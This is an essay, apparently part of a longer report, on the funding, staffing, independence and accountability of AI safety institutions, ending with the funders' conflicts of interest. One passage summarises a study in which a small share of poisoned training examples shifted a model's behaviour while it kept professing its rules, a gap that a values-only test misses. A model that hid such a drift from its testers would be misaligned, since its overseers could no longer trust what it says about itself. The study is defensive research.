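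Irving described one such hole in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR, ran experiments at OpenAI in which two people argued about a physics problem before a judge who did not know the answer. The dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated, false argument in which neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could only say that the argument had a flaw somewhere. Two superintelligent models might get stuck in the same way, so debate would not reliably reward the honest one. Irving said nobody has a good solution yet.

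The Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, about a fifth of it (£5.6 million) from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the other contributors, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

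The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes how the institute judges applications. In the first stage, researchers at a university, nonprofit or company submit a short proposal. Reviewers judge whether it is relevant, feasible, original and likely to be useful, and whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor, and a panel that excludes the sponsor then assesses the full application. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million. The project also offers cloud computing from Amazon and credits for using companies' models, which eases academics' shortage of compute.

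The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 8 percent of the total. If the projects shared the whole fund, they received an average of about £450,000 each. They draw on mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including what a system should be made to forget. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make it easier to predict what a training method will produce.

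Two features of the process weaken its independence. After the panel assesses applications, each funder may also score them by its own criteria, and the founding funders included Anthropic and Amazon. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and his nonprofit, LawZero, received one of the grants. The separate panel is a reasonable safeguard, but in such a small field the advisers will often know the applicants or be among them.

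### What one funded project found

A company can't train a model on every situation the model will face. One proposed remedy is "alignment midtraining", in which a model is trained on many documents about how it ought to behave before its final training on examples. This is meant to give the model motives that carry over to new situations.

The Alignment Project funded *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which tried this on models that assigned trading ships in an invented world. Some models first trained on text about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the researchers later made the two conflict, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit-trained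 model chose profit 92 percent of the time.

The researchers then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

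Midtraining also did not make models reliably follow rules that the final examples left out. The examples illustrated five of the charter's seven rules. One large model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a version trained on unrelated text. That is an improvement, but 53 percent would be a poor rate for a rule against disabling a safety system, for example.

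The research was worth funding because it exposed a weakness in a method that many people hope will work. But the setting was artificial, and Baines and colleagues warned that frontier companies may do midtraining differently. They could not check, since companies do not publish all their methods.

### The team that left

In June 2026, members of the institute's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, founded a nonprofit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Irving left the government to become its chief scientist. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered the launch in *Import AI 461* and quoted the founders' view that "alignment is not on track" (Clark, 2026). The founders hoped to raise $100–150 million at first, roughly three or four times the Alignment Project's whole fund, and to use AI agents for much of the research. They decided against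 joining a frontier company partly because an independent group could speak more loudly if it found that alignment is harder than people think.

The government had promised a second round of grants for summer 2026. By August the AI Security Institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The departures may be part of the reason. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the project was a bet that the best researchers in many fields had hardly tried to solve alignment. A single round of grants is a small test of that bet, and the people who designed the project are now continuing it outside government.

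### The case for public leadership

Ministers have to explain the institute's work in public. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government's models of frontier AI risk were adequate, and the responsible minister replied two weeks later (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Nobody can require MIRI's board or Anthropic's trustees to explain their work in public. Voters can also remove the government, although few are likely to base their vote on AI testing policy.

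The institute has no product to launch, so it gains nothing from declaring a model safe in time for a release. It can also give the government in-house expertise that would otherwise have to come from the companies. In CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, Narayan argued that scientists inside government can understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". Companies may also tell a state things they would not tell a university, because officials can hold security clearances and know about threats that the companies can't see.

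Yet governments have commercial interests too. DSIT, which runs the institute, also has a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to build up Britain's AI industry. When the government announced the alignment grants, it argued that progress on alignment would encourage people to adopt AI. A department that wants faster adoption could find a frightening test result inconvenient, although the institute has published worrying findings.

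### Money, permission and politics

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). That is large compared with most charities' budgets, but Anthropic raised more than 500 times as much by selling shares the following month. Tom Quinn, writing about the Alignment Project, had already questioned whether spending on safety could keep pace with the industry's growth. Testing is also getting more expensive. The institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

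The companies help to fill the gap, which creates another dependence. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a new biosecurity programme will get £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. techUK, the industry's trade association, had asked for more money for the institute. The association may simply value good testing, but companies also have little to fear from a tester that can't block a release.

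No British law requires companies to let the institute test their models before release, so, like METR, it needs their consent. The journalist Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. A legal right to test would make its access more secure, but the institute might then have to act as a regulator, and companies might share less voluntarily.

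Political priorities are harder to secure by law. Three governments have kept the institute going, led by Rishi Sunak, who founded it, Keir Starmer, whose government renamed it, and Andy Burnham, to whom the institute wrote in November (AI Security Institute, 2026). But the October money came in a package that was also meant to help British AI firms grow (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), and the government justified the security spending mainly by citing cyber and biological threats. Research on a superintelligence that nobody has built could easily lose out to work on threats that are already in the news.

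The American institute changed course more sharply. Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Paul Christiano joined in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to new models. In June 2025 Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord, which provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor at each company. The Associated Press reported that the companies had promised to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, and Anthropic and OpenAI have so far chosen their own evaluators. An auditor that a company picks and can replace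 is a weaker check than a public institute with a right to enter the company, though neither Britain nor the United States has such an institute.

### A CERN for AI

Some people want governments to build a laboratory together, on the model of CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, but they disagree about what it should do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) considered a joint project for safety research, with plenty of compute and access to companies' models. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed making one secure international laboratory the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Hogarth had suggested a similar idea in the *Financial Times* two months before he took over the British taskforce. Demis Hassabis has also called for an international research centre like CERN and a body to monitor unsafe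 projects.

Such a laboratory could be built too late. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, four years after twelve countries signed its founding convention. Governments can move faster on less ambitious projects, as Britain did when it turned a taskforce into an institute in seven months. But distributing £27 million in grants is much easier than agreeing on who will own and control a superintelligence.

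CERN is also an awkward model because its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. If a laboratory with the world's most capable AI published everything, it would help others copy the AI, and its members would worry about one another's spies. If it kept its work secret, outsiders would have as much trouble checking that work as they had with MIRI's private research. A laboratory that did only safety research could be far more open. But Ho and colleagues warned that companies might refuse it access to their models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work is most directly useful.

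A laboratory with a monopoly would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled it would control the most powerful technology in the world, and no rival could show that its methods were unsafe. Supporters can fairly reply that a few company founders are already gaining that kind of power, and that a board of several governments would be harder for one person to control. But people in countries without a seat on the board would have no more say than they do now. The monopoly would also require the United States and China to accept inspections and close their own projects. A laboratory that did only safety research would avoid these problems, but it would leave companies free to decide what to build.

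## The cases compared: money, staff, access and independence

Nine organisations have led, or tried to lead, some part of this research. The ratings below compare them with one another as they stood in late 2026, except for FHI, which closed in 2024. The ratings are judgements, and each entry gives the main reason for its rating.

| | Money | Skilled staff | Compute and models | Independence from commercial pressure | Accountability to the public |
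|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Fair: spent $7.1m in 2025 and has since rebuilt its reserves | Fair: strong mathematicians, but few of them | Weak: no special access | Strong: sells nothing | Weak: outsiders can't replace its board |
| FHI | Fair: a £13.3m grant, much of it unspent | Strong: about 40 staff at its peak | Weak: no frontier model | Strong: donors and Oxford paid | Weak: Oxford barely explained the closure |
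| CHAI | Fair: over $17m from one donor | Strong: professors from three universities | Weak: no frontier model | Strong: universities employ the professors | Fair: publishes its results, but the public has no say |
| Google DeepMind | Strong: Google pays | Strong: a large laboratory with its own safety team | Strong: builds Gemini | Weak: Google refused it independence | Weak: the 2014 terms are still secret |
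| OpenAI | Strong: Microsoft alone invested over $13bn | Fair: able researchers, but safety teams keep breaking up | Strong: builds GPT models | Weak: withheld compute from its own safety team | Fair: two attorneys general set conditions |
| Anthropic | Strong: raised $93.5bn from its share sale | Strong: founders who had led frontier research | Strong: builds Claude | Weak: dropped its pause pledge under competition | Fair: METR can publish findings, but the trust agreement was still secret in October |
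| METR | Fair: $71m in commitments in six months | Fair: skilled but small teams | Fair: deep access when companies agree | Fair: takes no company money but needs free access | Fair: publishes, with some redactions |
| LawZero | Fair: about $30m to start | Fair: Bengio and a small team | Weak: planned to use downloadable models | Strong: a charity with no product to sell | Weak: outsiders can't replace its board |
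| UK AI Security Institute | Fair: another £120m promised in October 2026 | Strong: over 100 technical recruits, though alignment staff left | Fair: early access by consent | Fair: no product, but its department promotes AI | Strong: ministers answer to Parliament |

The three frontier companies have the most money and the best models, but they also face the most commercial pressure because investors and customers paid for those models. Only METR and the British institute avoid a weak rating. Both examine models that other people build, and they need the builders' consent to do so.

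### Who has paid for the research

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others had founded the year before. FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects in its first round of grants, an average of roughly $190,000 each. FHI, a university institute, received £1 million of Musk's giving that year. But he gave OpenAI, a laboratory that was building AI, $38 million in its early years, nearly four times what he gave FLI.

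Open Philanthropy made a similar choice in March 2017, when it recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. This was more than it had given any other group working on AI risk and eight times what it gave MIRI that October. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), its staff wrote that they expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and visit about once a week, partly to encourage alignment research. The staff thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks.

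Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but its influence didn't last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft eventually invested more than 400 times as much as Open Philanthropy had given. Most of OpenAI's work in 2017 was on making AI more capable, so the grant also helped pay for that work.

The FTX Future Fund, which made large charitable grants for the cryptocurrency firm, briefly looked like another major source of money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how FTX's collapse in November 2022 hurt nonprofits that were counting on its promised grants. Some also had to return money they had already received. Anthropic fared better. It kept the $500 million FTX had invested because it had given FTX shares in exchange, and the sale of those shares in 2024 raised $884 million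 to repay FTX's customers. Creditors can reclaim a charitable gift more easily because the donor gets no such asset in return.

Giving has since grown quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund updated on 1 November, estimates how much 13 funders give to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
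| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m |
| Seven others | About $32m | About $138m |
| Total | About $566m | About $1.85bn |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 total and should supply a little over half in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and the totals count some money twice, for example when Coefficient funds an organisation that makes its own grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower figure for 2025, $351 million, which covers technical safety, security and efforts to expand the field. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to the same kinds of work.

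Nearly all the large funders have been in the field for years. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation.

Even the 2026 total is only about 2 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, though a company spends most of its money on building and selling AI. The leading companies have given little of their money through their joint charity fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started in October 2023 with just over $10 million. Manifund thinks the fund is now winding down.

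### Dependence on a few people

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all its causes, including global health, and just over $200 million of that came from other donors.

The alternatives to Coefficient are not fully separate from it. SFF used to spend Tallinn's money, so researchers could apply there if Coefficient turned them down. SFF gave about $34 million in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share at 86 percent. In SFF's main round for 2026, Tallinn is providing $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million, or 46 percent of the total. SFF's own evaluators still make the recommendations, so applicants get a second opinion, but a falling-out with Moskovitz could now reduce the field's funding from both Coefficient and SFF.

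Many grantees rely on the same donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research group's main supporters. Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit, has $160 million from Coefficient and, according to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, is starting with no other funder. It hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results to show.

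Having one large donor speeds up funding. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute, whereas Oxford's bureaucracy held up even small grants to FHI. But a typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it, so a few people's blind spots can affect much of the field.

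Donors can also withdraw support for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A tenured professor who lost a grant that way would still have a salary.

In a 2025 post that Transformer quotes, Coefficient conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to make new bets. Transformer, which reports on this dependence, discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.

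### Donors with shares in AI companies

Some donors also own or have owned shares in frontier companies. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. According to the entry *Dustin Moskovitz* on Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If so, they can no longer keep the profits, but their charities will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

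Anthropic's founders could soon become much larger donors than either. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported. In early 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer valued those pledges at $37.8 billion. The founders own roughly 9 percent of a company that investors valued at about $1.5 trillion in November, so the pledges are now worth about

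0.80 × 0.09 × $1,500 billion = $108 billion.

That is 27 times the $4 billion that Moskovitz and Tuna had given to all causes by late 2025, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). The pledges aren't legally binding, the share price may fall, and much of the money may go to other causes. But even a tenth of the money would fund nearly six years of donations at the 2026 level.

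*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares safety organisations that depend on Anthropic wealth to an institute funded by the company whose drugs it evaluates. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest, the institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work. The safety organisations might likewise find it harder to say that someone should restrain Anthropic.

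A pause in AI development could also reduce the money available for checking AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he argues that philanthropy should help create guardrails for AI because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want [companies] regulating themselves." If a long pause halved the companies' share prices, it would also halve the value of any shares their owners had donated that were still unsold.

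So far, the donors with the longest records have not used their giving to protect their investments. Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants governments to stop companies like Anthropic from building superintelligence. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. But both men were rich before Anthropic existed, and an employee with most of their savings in Anthropic shares has more to lose. Critics quoted in Transformer expect such donors to favour charities whose work suits the company.

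Some organisations have adopted rules to limit conflicts of interest. In October 2026, Coefficient said that when it or Good Ventures invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it will normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. But at the time of Transformer's reporting, Epoch AI accepted money from large AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from frontier companies' employees. Evaluators have the most reason to refuse such money, because readers need to trust their verdicts on particular companies.

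### Who does the research

In September 2025 an analyst counted about 1,100 full-time workers at organisations focused on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. Of the technical researchers, roughly 350 worked at nonprofits and small companies, 130 at universities, 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, and 50 in government.

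These numbers, which make nonprofits look dominant, depend heavily on what the analyst included. The analyst listed organisations and research groups known for AI safety and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. A member of CHAI objected that the group had about 18 technical researchers, not 10, and that the count missed many academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. Someone at a Cambridge centre thought perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed for it worked on the risks of very advanced AI. The list also has two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 people and one with 40.

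A broader definition gives companies and universities a larger share. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, another unofficial reference page, cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people" that includes researchers at major companies and in academia. Leech's 2020 estimate was broader still, because it gave ordinary academics partial credit for work that happened to help.

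Measures of output are no more neutral. Google DeepMind had more citations than the top four academic institutions combined in a count covering 2020 to March 2025, but the count included only papers on generative AI, so it would leave out CHAI's theorems about off switches. No citation count can include research that MIRI never published. Citation counts also don't measure work such as finding a fault in a company's monitoring system, which may be the most useful thing an evaluator does in a year.

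Researchers also change employers too often for the sectors to remain separate. Jan Leike spent time at FHI in Oxford, then worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British institute and then left for Resolution. Karnofsky went from assessing charities at GiveWell to running Open Philanthropy, and sat on OpenAI's board. He now works at Anthropic, where he led the development of the 2026 policy that dropped the company's pause pledge.

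These moves spread knowledge, but they mean that people often regulate, fund or evaluate their former colleagues. Funders also lose staff to one another. Michael Belinsky, who ran the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November.

Charities also train people who go on to work elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes MATS, a training programme that accepts around 100 people a year, or 4 to 7 percent of applicants. MATS reports that over 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, and they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. Donors are therefore helping to pay for the training of companies' safety staff, though they may be happy to do so.

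### Access to models

Donors can buy compute more easily than access to a company's models. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets, and Nvidia promised in October 2026 to give $250 million worth of compute over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The extra compute does not give researchers access to unreleased Claude or GPT models.

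METR and the British institute both depend on companies for that kind of access, although donations fund METR and taxes fund the institute. Working inside a company does not guarantee resources, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

Theory used to be the exception, because MIRI and CHAI could make progress with mathematicians and very little computing. Resolution's founders think this is changing because frontier models are now good enough to contribute to alignment theory, and they plan to use them for much of the work. If they are right, theorists will increasingly need the companies' best models too, although paying for ordinary use of a model is much easier than getting permission to examine its training.

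### When the mission conflicted with money or management

Promises about safety proved weak at all three frontier companies. Google signed a military agreement that appears to conflict with its 2014 promise to DeepMind's founders, OpenAI withheld compute from a safety team, and Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause. The circumstances differed, but in each case the people who wanted the promise kept had no practical way to enforce it. The companies did sometimes make sacrifices, such as when Anthropic held back its first Claude and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but in both cases the company itself chose to do so.

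OpenAI's restructuring went differently because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal power over it, and they obtained conditions that OpenAI's directors might not have chosen. This happened only once, and it depended on OpenAI having started as a charity, so a state may not have similar power over an ordinary company.

Staff at companies, universities and governments often leave to start new organisations. Some of OpenAI's staff founded Anthropic, FHI's governance team became an independent centre, and members of the British institute's alignment team helped to found Resolution. Employers in all three sectors therefore can't count on keeping a safety team. The departures also gave donors and investors more influence, because the new organisations needed their money.

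Nonprofits have had fewer open conflicts with their donors. After MIRI turned from research to campaigning, its 2025 fundraiser fell well short of its target, but two large gifts soon made up the difference. METR has felt pressure even from companies that don't pay it. Its wish to keep good relations with them influenced how it drafted and redacted its report on OpenAI. An evaluator therefore needs secure access as well as independent funding.

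FHI is the only one of these organisations closed by its host. CHAI has lasted ten years at Berkeley with money from the same main donor, so Oxford's decision reflects FHI's place in a philosophy faculty more than it reflects universities in general. The OpenAI staff revolt of 2023 is also a single case, and it was not about a dangerous product.

### Who has to answer to the public

Of the nine organisations, only the British institute reports to elected politicians. Companies have to disclose some information to investors and courts, and a university can question its own centres. The donors who support much of the outside research face fewer demands to explain themselves than any of these organisations.

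Some donors are much more open than others. SFF publishes its recommendations, and its head admitted in September 2026 that a new process had caused confusion and delays. Manifund lets anyone see the projects it funds. Coefficient publishes a database of grants, but as of 1 November it did not include the $160 million for Resolution or a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, both of which Coefficient had announced elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but it had not published a list by November. Its giving was much smaller before the restructuring, when OpenAI's nonprofit reported about $7.6 million in grants on its 2024 tax return.

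Personal ties are harder for outsiders to see than grants. Open Philanthropy's 2017 page on its OpenAI grant disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing such relationships and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Privacy is a fair concern, but readers need to know about these ties to judge whether a funder or an evaluator is independent. Karnofsky has since married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. The funder he once led pays for much of the work of Redwood, whose chief scientist helped to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.
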